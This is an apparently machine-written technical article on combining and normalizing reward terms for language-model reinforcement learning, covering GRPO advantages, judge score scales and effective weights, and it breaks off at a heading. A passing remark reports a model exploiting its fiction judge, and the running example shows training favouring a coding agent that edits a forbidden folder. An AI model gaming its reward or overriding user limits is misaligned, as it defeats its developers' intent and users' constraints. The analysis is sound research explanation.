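# Weighting and normalizing the terms of a composite reward for language models

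## What is a composite reward, and how does it change a model?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers train large language models this way after the models have learned to predict text, to improve their reasoning, coding or handling of requests. One score rarely covers everything a developer wants. For example, a program can pass its tests and still ignore half of what the user asked for. Developers therefore compute several scores separately and combine them, usually as a weighted sum, into a composite reward.

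*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple composite reward used to train the reasoning model R1-Zero. An accuracy term checked the final answer by rule or ran the code against test cases, and a format term checked that the model put its reasoning between the prescribed tags. The two terms had equal weight. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so for its successor DeepSeek-AI added a third term, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. This term slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people find the output easier to read.

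### A coding agent with three reward terms

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. A user might ask it to fix a bug in a web shop, keep the change small, and not touch the folder `payments/`. The reward for each attempt has three terms.

The task-success term comes from a verifier, here a program that runs the test suite and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) uses this all-or-nothing form for a coding agent. An attempt earns the full core score only if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. A verifier can also return the wrong result. In the team's training setup, faults such as wrong environment variables corrupted the result on roughly 6–7% of samples until engineers fixed them.

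The intent term comes from a second model, the judge, which reads the request and the finished change and returns a graded score between 0 and 1 for how well the change does what the user asked, within the limits the user set. Some judges use a rubric, a list of criteria. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a training method for software agents, a model writes a new rubric for each reported issue. Each criterion has a plain-language rule, a description of its target and a weight. Some criteria constrain the edit, for instance by requiring it to preserve a given property of the code. A score from such a rubric already depends on the criteria's weights before it enters the composite reward.

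The last term is a penalty of −1 if the attempt changed any file in `payments/`, and 0 otherwise. Simple code can check this by comparing file paths. The penalty overlaps with the intent term, since the ban on `payments/` is one of the user's limits. But a rule catches breaches that a judge might miss, and a separate term lets the developer set its weight independently.

Write $r_{k,i}$ for the score of attempt $i$ on term $k$. The composite reward is then

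$$R_i=\sum_k w_k\,r_{k,i}$$

and the coefficient $w_k$ that the developer writes in front of a term is its nominal weight. Suppose the developer chooses 1 for the tests, 1 for the judge and 0.5 for the penalty.

The KAT-Coder reward, described in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, has a similar structure. The core task score has the highest weight, rule-based penalties apply whether or not the attempt succeeds, and a judge model assesses how the agent worked. Failed attempts also get partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. The six penalties cover repeated text, garbled characters and faulty or excessive tool calls, and the judge's rubric covers diagnosis, verification and execution strategy. Unlike the web-shop example, the KAT-Coder reward has no penalty or rubric heading about limits set by the user.

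### From a score to a change in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. Its parameters $\theta$ therefore fix a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training should raise the expected reward, but nobody can differentiate a test suite with respect to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods avoid the difficulty by differentiating the probability of the response instead of its score:

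$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first factor, $A$, is the advantage, a single number that sets the size and sign of the update. The second is the direction in which the parameters must move to make this response more probable. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward affects the parameters only through $A$, so that one number has to reflect whatever balance the developer intended between passing tests and respecting `payments/`.

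The simplest choice for $A$ is the reward itself, which works on average but is noisy. If all rewards are positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and good responses gain on the others only because they are pushed up more. The standard remedy, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would typically get on this prompt. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can considerably reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to supply the baseline.

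### GRPO step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) computes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the second network. One round works as follows.

1. The current model samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1* the group has 16 responses, and each training step covers 32 prompts.
2. The reward functions score every response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
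4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},\qquad \bar R=\frac1G\sum_j R_j,\qquad s_R=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

5. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Then the next round begins.

Four attempts at the web-shop bug show how the numbers come out.

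| Attempt | Tests | Judge | Penalty | Total $R_i$ | $R_i-\bar R$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug, edits `payments/` | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| B: fixes the bug, leaves `payments/` alone | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| C: keeps to every limit, does not fix the bug | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D: does not fix the bug, a large and messy change | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

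The mean total is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Training pushes B strongly upwards and D equally strongly downwards. Attempt A becomes slightly more likely even though it broke an explicit prohibition, while attempt C, which respected it, becomes slightly less likely. Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers A's total to 0.8 and its advantage from +0.2 to −0.25. C's advantage rises from −0.2 to −0.05, although nothing about C has changed, because an advantage in GRPO is, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, entirely about a response's value relative to its peers from the same prompt.

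Every token in a response receives the same advantage. In attempt A, the lines that repaired the bug and the lines that altered a payment file both receive +0.2, and only comparison across many groups can separate the two. The exact values also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Wang and colleagues divide by $G$ inside it, as in the formula above. Dividing by $G-1$ would shrink all four advantages by about 13% without changing their order or proportions.

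The full objective adds two safeguards. In the form that DeepSeek-AI gives, GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change the model a lot based on one batch. The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model before this training. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

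PPO and GRPO apply the KL penalty at different points, which matters for a composite reward. Wang and colleagues explain that the usual PPO setup for learning from human preferences subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, so the penalty acts as another reward term. GRPO keeps the penalty outside the advantage, so dividing by $s_R$ does not affect it. Multiplying every reward weight by ten in GRPO therefore changes neither the advantages nor their balance against the KL penalty. Some recipes, including those for the OLMo 3 and Magistral models, drop the KL penalty.

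GRPO does not suit every agent. The KwaiKAT Team chose PPO, partly because the software around a coding agent often splits one session into several training samples with different beginnings, so it is unclear which samples to group together. Both methods can use a weighted sum of rewards, but dividing by a group's standard deviation is specific to the GRPO family.

### Groups with no variation

If all responses in a group earn the same total, every difference from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation, and dividing one by the other gives 0/0, which is undefined. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on how far each policy update should go, therefore includes a small positive constant in the formula to prevent division by zero. Each advantage is then zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update, whether the responses were all good or all bad.

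When a verifier is the only reward, all the responses in a group often get the same score, because every response passes on an easy prompt and fails on a very hard one. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, found that the number of prompts with all-correct responses keeps growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch have any effect. It therefore samples more prompts than it needs and discards those on which the group's accuracy is 0 or 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions another remedy, which is to compare each response with a fixed constant instead of the group mean, so that even a group with identical scores produces an update.

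A composite reward makes such groups rarer, since a graded judge score will usually differ a little from one attempt to the next. But a single term can still have no effect when the total varies. If all four attempts at the web-shop bug fail the tests, or all four pass, the task-success term cancels out of every difference from the mean. The judge and the penalty alone then determine which attempts become more likely, regardless of the nominal weight on the tests.

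The total can also stay constant while the terms vary. An attempt that passes the tests, edits `payments/` and gets 0.5 from the judge totals 1.0, and so does an attempt that fails the tests and gets the judge's full mark. If a group contains only these two kinds of attempt, the reward produces no update, even though the attempts differ in what the user cares about. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two binary rewards and three responses. Two responses earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so all three total 1 and get an advantage of zero.

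### Two places to normalize

How much a term varies within a group is its spread, the standard deviation of that term over the group's responses:

$$s_k=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_i\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)^2}$$

In the table above, the spread is 0.5 for the tests, about 0.22 for the judge and about 0.43 for the penalty. These values are specific to that group and would differ for another prompt, or for the same prompt later in training.

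Joint normalization adds the weighted terms first and standardizes the sum. It is what GRPO does when a developer hands it a composite reward, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the usual practice. Written out by term, the advantage is

$$A_i^{\text{joint}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{s_R}$$

with one divisor, the standard deviation of the total, for all terms alike.

Per-term normalization standardizes each term within the group first and adds the weighted results afterwards:

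$$A_i^{\text{per-term}}=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{s_k}$$

Each term in this formula has its own divisor, and a term that doesn't vary within the group contributes zero. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with all weights equal to 1. Liu and colleagues allow unequal weights and also normalize across the whole batch.

The two formulas use the same nominal weights but generally produce different advantages. The developer of the web-shop agent gave the tests and the judge a weight of 1 each, perhaps to express that finishing the task and following the user's instructions matter equally. In the group of four, the test results vary more than twice as much as the judge scores. Joint normalization carries that difference into the advantage, while per-term normalization removes it. A term's effective weight is its coefficient in the advantage when every term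 is measured in units of its own spread. It can therefore differ from the weight in the configuration file. The question is whether training follows the priorities the developer wrote down and, if not, whether it favours finishing the task or following the user's instructions.

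## Why do judge scores, checker verdicts and penalties not share a scale?

Reward terms can differ in their range, their spread within a group, the shape of their distribution, and how they change as the model improves. The three terms of the web-shop reward each span exactly one point, but they can still differ in the other ways. A conversion that removes one of these differences usually leaves the others in place.

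### Range, spread, shape and drift

Range is the easiest mismatch to notice. A verifier returns 0 or 1, a judge may rate on a scale from 1 to 10, and a reward model (a model trained to score responses) may give most responses something between −3 and 3. If each term has a nominal weight of 1, the reward model can move the total by six points and the verifier by one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and judges to pick the best of many sampled answers. They had to reconcile unbounded scores, such as log-likelihoods, with probabilities and yes-or-no verdicts.

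Putting two terms on the same range does not give them the same influence. Suppose eight attempts at the web-shop bug split evenly on the tests, four passing and four failing. A judge rates them from 1 to 10, giving four of them an 8 and the other four a 9. The developer converts the ratings with $(s-1)/9$ so that both terms run from 0 to 1, which turns the judge's scores into 0.78 and 0.89. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the test results but only 0.056 for the judge scores. With equal weights, an attempt that fails the tests and gets the better rating still ends up 0.89 points behind one that passes with the worse rating. The judge scores would have to be weighted nine times as heavily as the test results for the two terms to vary equally.

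A term that is constant within a group has no effect on the advantages. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to plan, shows that a nearly constant judge score has almost no effect either. When such a judge scores intent, training rewards little besides finishing the task, even though the configuration file gives intent and task completion equal weight.

Some judges do bunch their scores this way. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots the scores, from 1 to 10, that four language models gave to candidate solutions of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much of the scale, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and especially Qwen3-235B-A22B put most of their scores near 10. Rewording the prompt for the two GPT-OSS judges shifted their scores but hardly changed the order of the solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9 after averaging 64 ratings per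 solution. So a new judge, or just a new judge prompt, can change a term's spread while its nominal weight stays the same. Rule-based scores can bunch too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a text-similarity measure can give more than 0.9 both to a response with one mistake and to a response with ten.

Two terms with equal spread can still affect the reward differently if their scores are distributed differently. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, half pass the tests and one edits `payments/`. A two-valued term with a gap of 1 has spread $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses with the higher value. That gives 0.5 for the tests and 0.24 for the penalty. If the developer raises the penalty's weight to about 2.1, the spreads match. Relative to the group's mean, the tests then move every attempt up or down by 0.5, while the penalty moves the one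 offender down by 1.9 and the other fifteen up by 0.13. A developer may well want that for a forbidden action, but can't see it from the standard deviation alone. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found similar variety among their verifiers on a single set of responses. Some verifiers' scores formed two sharp clusters, some leaned heavily to one end, and others were nearly flat or noisy.

Reward terms that are balanced at the start of training can become unbalanced as their scores change. When the pass rate climbs from 50% to 95%, the standard deviation of the test results falls from 0.5 to about 0.22, so the judge gains influence if the spread of its own scores holds steady, which it may not. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. The judge's average score rose steadily until it was nearly saturated, while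 the model's win rate against its untrained version on a separate benchmark showed no consistent improvement. Near saturation, the scores have little room to differ, and the part of the rise that came from exploiting the judge did not reflect better writing.

### The units of a reward model

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ on prompt $q$ is

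$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid q)=\sigma\big(r(q,y_w)-r(q,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(q,y_w)-r(q,y_l))$ over the recorded choices. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single score has no probabilistic meaning and isn't the chance that a response is correct.

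*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences only if the preferences contain no cycles of a certain kind (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that any such scores are unique up to an added constant. Each training pair compares responses to the same prompt, so every prompt can have its own constant. A score of 2 on a coding request may therefore represent a different quality from a score of 2 on a medical question. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant.

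The loss does fix the size of the unit, because doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows in a derivation that Bradley–Terry sets the scale of the random noise in people's judgments to 1. A gap of 1 then means that 73% of people prefer the better response, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The unit measures how reliably people choose one response over another, not how much the difference matters to them, so it is rarely the unit a reward designer has in mind. If 95% of annotators prefer tidy formatting to messy formatting, and only 73% notice that a response overstepped a limit set by the user, the reward model learns a gap of 3 for the formatting and 1 for the limit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* makes the related point that Bradley–Terry scores can accurately represent habitual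 preferences, such as those for familiar formats or concise answers, that don't reflect a considered judgment.

Even this anchor fails when the annotators are unanimous, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between scores widens. The gap's final size then depends on how long training runs and what limits the scores. Noise also varies by subject, since some kinds of request are harder to judge. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using a single Bradley–Terry scale for all prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

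Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive number and adding a constant preserves their ranking. The ranking is enough when one reward model picks the best of several answers, but a weighted sum also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Training a model by squared error on labels between 0 and 1 at least ties its scores to the labels' scale. Even among scores in that range, though, the team warns that 0.8 can mean different things for different verifiers.

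### Common conversions

Engineers have a few standard ways to put scores on a common scale. The table applies them to four ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Conversion | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rescaling, $(s-1)/9$ | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Min-max, $(s-\min)/(\max-\min)$ | 0 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Z-score, $(s-\text{mean})/\text{spread}$ | −1.67 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
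| Sigmoid, $\sigma(s-5.5)$ | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Clipping to the band 4–8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Ranking, share of the others beaten | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Fixed rescaling, min-max and z-scoring are linear. They keep the order of the scores and the proportions between gaps, so the step from 2 to 7 stays five times as large as the step from 8 to 9. They differ in how they set the unit. Min-max uses the lowest and highest scores, so a single stray rating can squeeze the rest together. Without the 2 in the table, the ratings 7 and 9 would be 1 point apart instead of 0.29. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe plain min-max in one part of their paper and, in another, a version for the reward models that is less sensitive to outliers, which maps the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1.

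A z-score removes the original mean and spread of the scores, and its effect depends on which responses are used to calculate them. Normalizing over the whole batch preserves small differences within a group whose ratings are nearly equal, while normalizing within the group scales them up to the same spread as any other group's. Batch-wide z-scores suit a Bradley–Terry reward model less well because its scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. These constants add to the batch's standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt.

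A sigmoid also keeps the order, but it flattens both ends. In the table, the step from 2 to 7 becomes about seventeen times the step from 8 to 9. That works if anything above a certain quality is good enough, but not if the aim is to tell the best responses apart. Clipping preserves differences inside the band and erases those outside it, so the 8 and the 9 tie. Clipping a rare large penalty also limits its effect on training, and the developer may have wanted that effect. A yes-or-no cut-off is cruder still. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues had plenty of labelled answers, a classifier using graded scores beat one using binary votes by 2.9 to 6.4 points on five benchmarks. With few labels, simple cut-offs did about as well and were more robust, and the team's main method uses them.

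Ranking keeps only the order of a judge's ratings, so 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 give the same result as 2, 7, 8 and 9. This discards the size of the differences, but the judge no longer needs a meaningful scale. Motwani and colleagues have a judge compare the responses to a prompt in pairs, and they reward each response with the share of comparisons it wins. Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't change this reward as long as their order stays the same. The average reward in a group is always one half, so it cannot drift upwards. Replacing this reward with absolute scores cut the trained model's win rate on a fiction benchmark from 73.9% to 55.7%. On a set of health questions the difference was small, with a gain over the base model of 14.6% using comparisons and 13.4% using absolute scores. Motwani and colleagues suggest that criteria such as whether an answer lists all side effects are easier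 to check, so absolute scores already carry most of the information.

Ranking, min-max scaling and z-scoring within a group can all enlarge differences between scores, including those caused by noise. A judge gives slightly different scores to the same response when the request is worded differently, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that this noise affects GRPO when it is large compared with the true differences in a group. If four responses are equally good and their ratings differ only by noise, stretching the ratings to the full range rewards the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* remaps each criterion within the group to separate crowded scores, but keeps a group below a set threshold if all its scores started there. Otherwise the least bad of several responses that all miss an essential requirement could earn full credit.

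### How recent recipes convert judge scores

A language model that rates a response assigns a probability to every possible score, but most setups keep only the most likely score, so some information is lost before any rescaling. Suppose a judge is split 95% to 5% between a 4 and a 3 for one response, and 55% to 45% for another. Both responses receive a 4, but their expected scores are 3.95 and 3.55. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the expected score for this reason. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that such soft scores usually do better than single ratings, though no rating scale was reliably best across judges and datasets.

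Soft scores are also used in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. A plain average of the judges did no better than the best single judge. Their method beat the best single judge by giving confident judges more weight and leaving out responses on which the judges disagreed strongly.

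*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put a verifier's verdict and a KL penalty on a common scale. A verifier model compares an answer with a reference and outputs 1 or 0, and the reward is essentially the probability it gives to 1. The team standardizes this reward over the batch, setting it to zero if all rewards are equal, and then subtracts the KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Because the penalty is subtracted after standardization, a response whose log-probability has risen by 100 relative to the reference model loses one standard deviation of reward, whatever scale the verifier used. However, a graded score did not guarantee better training. When the team replaced an exact-match rule with a graded measure of word overlap, average accuracy in mathematics was 41.7%, compared with 57.2% under the exact-match rule and 43.4% for the untrained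 model.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* standardizes some reward terms but not the main one. Motwani and colleagues add two optional bonuses to the pairwise win rate. One favours responses whose internal representation differs from the others in the group, and the other favours responses that, when shown to the model as examples, make the others easier to predict. Both bonuses are z-scored within the batch and multiplied by 0.1, so each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The win rate is not standardized. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Each bonus therefore has about 30% of the win rate's influence, rather than the 10% its coefficient suggests, and more when the judge's comparisons are less consistent.

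The bonuses did not clearly help. The diversity bonus alone lowered the win rate against the base model from 69.3% to 48.9% on one writing benchmark and from 73.9% to 60.0% on another. With both bonuses, the win rates were 51.1% and 66.0%. On a third benchmark, the score rose from 80.9 to 82.3 with both bonuses. Motwani and colleagues tried no coefficient other than 0 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether the bonuses themselves were bad or were good but weighted too heavily.

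Another option is to change how the judge scores. *AffectOmni* (2026), a system that reasons about emotions in images and video, has the judge compare all candidates before rating them from 1 to 10, because independent ratings tended to drift and cluster. The ratings then enter a weighted sum, with optional division by the group's spread. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the judge to use its scale. Its verifier rates solutions from 0 to 10, and each rating $v$ is mapped to $\hat p=0.1+0.08v$. The reward is $\log\hat p$ if the solution is correct and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore earns −2.3, an undecided 5 earns −0.69 and a confident correct verdict earns −0.11. Keeping $\hat p$ between 0.1 and 0.9 prevents infinite losses. At first, the verifier rated almost everything highly. Later, on harder material, its ratings bunched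 around 5, and the team responded with a longer token budget, larger batches, a small bonus for varied output and the removal of the hardest problems.

### Importance depends on the range

None of these conversions determines how much a term should count. Decision analysts, who study how to choose between options with several objectives, have long dealt with the same problem. Someone looking for a flat cannot say whether rent matters more than commuting time without knowing which flats are on offer. Commuting time matters more if rents run from 900 to 920 euros and commutes from 10 to 90 minutes, but rent matters more if rents run from 600 to 2,000 euros and commutes from 20 to 25 minutes. *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015) therefore asks decision makers to consider the importance of marginal changes within an objective as well as the relative importance of the objectives.

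Swing weighting turns this into a procedure. The decision maker imagines an option that is at its worst on every objective and picks the objective whose improvement from worst to best would be most valuable. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion to their value. Dividing each swing's points by its width in raw units gives the objective's weight.

In the web shop, the developer might give 100 points to leaving `payments/` alone instead of editing it, and 80 to passing the tests instead of failing them. The judge's swing needs concrete endpoints, such as the large, messy change in attempt D, rated 0.3, and the careful change in attempt C, rated 0.9. Suppose the developer gives that swing 60 points. Each weight is the points divided by the size of the swing in raw units. The penalty and the tests each span one unit and the judge's swing spans 0.6,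 so the weights are 100, 80 and 100, or 1, 0.8 and 1 after dividing by 100.

Now the developer switches to a judge that rates the same two changes 0.75 and 0.90. The developer's priorities haven't changed, but the swing is now only 0.15, so the judge's weight has to rise from 1 to 4. If it stays at 1, the improvement from D to C is worth 15 points instead of 60. Passing the tests then counts more than five times as much as that improvement, so the reward favours finishing the task more than it did before, although nobody chose that change.

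Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. In a composite reward, this is the exchange rate between terms. Making up for failing the tests takes 0.8 points from the original judge, or 0.2 points from the new judge with its corrected weight. The developer can check these numbers by stating the trade-off in terms of actual attempts, such as how much better an attempt would have to follow the request to justify a failed test.

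Fixed endpoints like C and D keep their meaning throughout training, whereas standardizing a term within each group resets its range for every prompt. If all attempts respect the user's limits about equally well and their judge scores run from 0.80 to 0.83, the weight chosen for the difference between a messy change and a careful one now applies to a difference of 0.03.

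## What does normalizing the summed reward do to the weights?

Joint normalization divides all terms by the same number, so a term whose scores vary more within the group affects the advantage more. A short derivation gives the exact size of this effect.

### From nominal weight to effective weight

Take the joint formula and measure each term in units of its own spread, by writing $z_{k,i}=(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)/s_k$. Since $r_{k,i}-\bar r_k=s_k z_{k,i}$, the advantage becomes

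$$A_i^{\text{joint}}=\sum_k \frac{w_k s_k}{s_R}\,z_{k,i}$$

The fraction is the effective weight, $e_k=w_k s_k/s_R$: the nominal weight times the term's own spread, divided by the spread of the sum. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove the same result for a reward combined with penalties. The divisor depends on every term at once:

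$$s_R^2=\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2+2\sum_{j<k}w_j w_k c_{jk}$$

Here $c_{jk}$ is the covariance of terms $j$ and $k$ within the group. It is positive if responses that score high on one term tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on it. All terms share the same divisor, so it cancels in the ratio of two effective weights, which is $w_j s_j$ to $w_k s_k$.

In the group of four attempts at the web-shop bug, the summed reward had a spread of 0.5. The tests, with weight 1 and spread 0.5, have an effective weight of 1. The judge, with weight 1 and spread 0.22, has an effective weight of 0.43. The developer gave the penalty a weight of 0.5, half the judge's, but its spread is twice as large, so the two have the same influence in this group.

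### A balance that changes with the pass rate

Now suppose the judge's scores are closer together, with a spread of 0.05. Half of the attempts pass the tests, both nominal weights are 1, and the two terms are uncorrelated. The spread of the sum is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.05^2}\approx0.502$, so the effective weights are about 0.995 for the tests and 0.10 for the judge. A typical difference in test results moves the advantage ten times as far as a typical difference in judge scores, even though the nominal weights are equal.

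If every attempt passes, the spread of the test results is zero, and the spread of the sum is the judge's 0.05. The judge's effective weight is then 0.05/0.05 = 1. Its nominal weight no longer matters, since a weight of 0.1 would shrink the numerator and the divisor by the same factor. The table shows the cases in between for a group of 16 attempts.

| Attempts that pass | Spread of tests | Effective weight of tests | Effective weight of judge | Advantage gained per 0.1 of judge score |
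|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.993 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 0.989 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.979 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The judge's effective weight rises slowly to 0.20 and then jumps to 1 when the last failure disappears. The same happens when passes become rare, since one, two or four passes give the same numbers as fifteen, fourteen or twelve. On prompts that the model always or never solves, small differences in the judge's scores therefore produce full-size updates, while on all other prompts passing the tests has more influence than the judge. As the model improves, prompts move from one group to the other.

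Normalizing the summed reward doesn't change the raw exchange rate between terms. With the group's mean and spread held fixed, one more point on term $k$ adds $w_k/s_R$ to the advantage, so the exchange rate between two terms is the ratio of their nominal weights in every group. In the example, it takes a full judge point to make up for a failed test. Judge scores with a spread of 0.05 rarely differ by more than 0.2, so the judge score only affects the order of attempts with the same test result. This is a distortion if the developer wrote 1 and 1 to give the terms equal influence, but not if they chose the weights as the relative values of one raw point on each term, for instance by swing weighting, because normalization preserves those values within each group.

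Girgis and colleagues tracked the effective weights while training an agent to cross a simulated ten-by-ten grid to a goal, with one penalty for stepping on lava and another for letting its battery run low. A separate procedure raised a penalty's nominal weight when the agent incurred that penalty too often and lowered it otherwise. With joint normalization, the learned nominal weights of the penalties stayed small, but their effective weights were larger and much noisier. About 150,000 steps into training, reaching the goal and avoiding lava swapped places in order of importance.

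The team saw a similar mismatch when it trained a driving model in a simulator. The procedure gave nearly all the nominal weight to staying on the drivable area and almost none to the main objective, which includes progress along the route. Yet progress kept rising for much of the training, and the drivable-area term never reached its target. Girgis and colleagues attribute such results to a bias towards terms with high variance. The formula also suggests a more specific explanation, which is that the drivable-area term drops out of the advantage, however large its nominal weight, when all the sampled drives in a group stay on the road or all leave it.

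### Leaving out the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects to dividing by each question's standard deviation for a different reason. The division gives more weight to questions on which the responses score nearly alike, which the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias. With a single 0-or-1 reward and a pass rate of $p$, it multiplies the differences from the mean by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 when half the responses are correct and 4.1 when 15 of 16 are. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, the more common practice in reinforcement learning, doesn't have this effect because all questions share one divisor.

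Their derivation of the policy gradient, with the group mean as the baseline, contains no division by the spread. Dr. GRPO, their version of the algorithm, therefore drops it. It also drops GRPO's division by response length, which softens the penalty for long wrong answers. For a composite reward, the advantage without division by the spread is

$$A_i^{\text{Dr}}=\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)=\sum_k w_k s_k\,z_{k,i}=s_R\,A_i^{\text{joint}}$$

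Normalizing the summed reward multiplies every coefficient by the same number, $s_R$, so the relative weights of the terms within a group don't change. In the example with a judge spread of 0.05, the tests still outweigh the judge ten to one. Normalizing changes only the overall size of the advantages, and therefore how much each prompt counts. *GDPO*, by Liu and colleagues, gives an example with two responses. With division by the standard deviation, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, as totals of 0 and 2. Without it, the first pair gives −0.5 and +0.5, and the second gives −1 and +1.

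Changing how much each prompt counts can still shift the balance between the reward terms over a batch. Suppose eight of 16 attempts pass on each prompt in half the batch, and all 16 pass on each prompt in the other half.

| | Tests, mixed groups | Tests, all-pass groups | Tests, average | Judge, mixed groups | Judge, all-pass groups | Judge, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With division | 0.995 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 |
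| Without division | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The division gives the two terms about the same average coefficient, whereas without it the tests' average coefficient is five times the judge's. The average is a crude measure, since different prompts push the model's parameters in different directions, but it shows how a choice about question difficulty can give finishing the task more weight than following the user's instructions. Without division, training follows the gradient of the expected total reward, so a judge point is worth the same on every prompt, but division makes it worth ten times as much in the all-pass groups as in the mixed ones.

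The experiments in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* provide little evidence about this balance, because their only reward was a 0-or-1 check of the final answer. Liu and colleagues report in *GDPO* that DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves out the division. When they trained a model on tool calling without the division, it learned correctness but not the required format.

### When the terms are correlated

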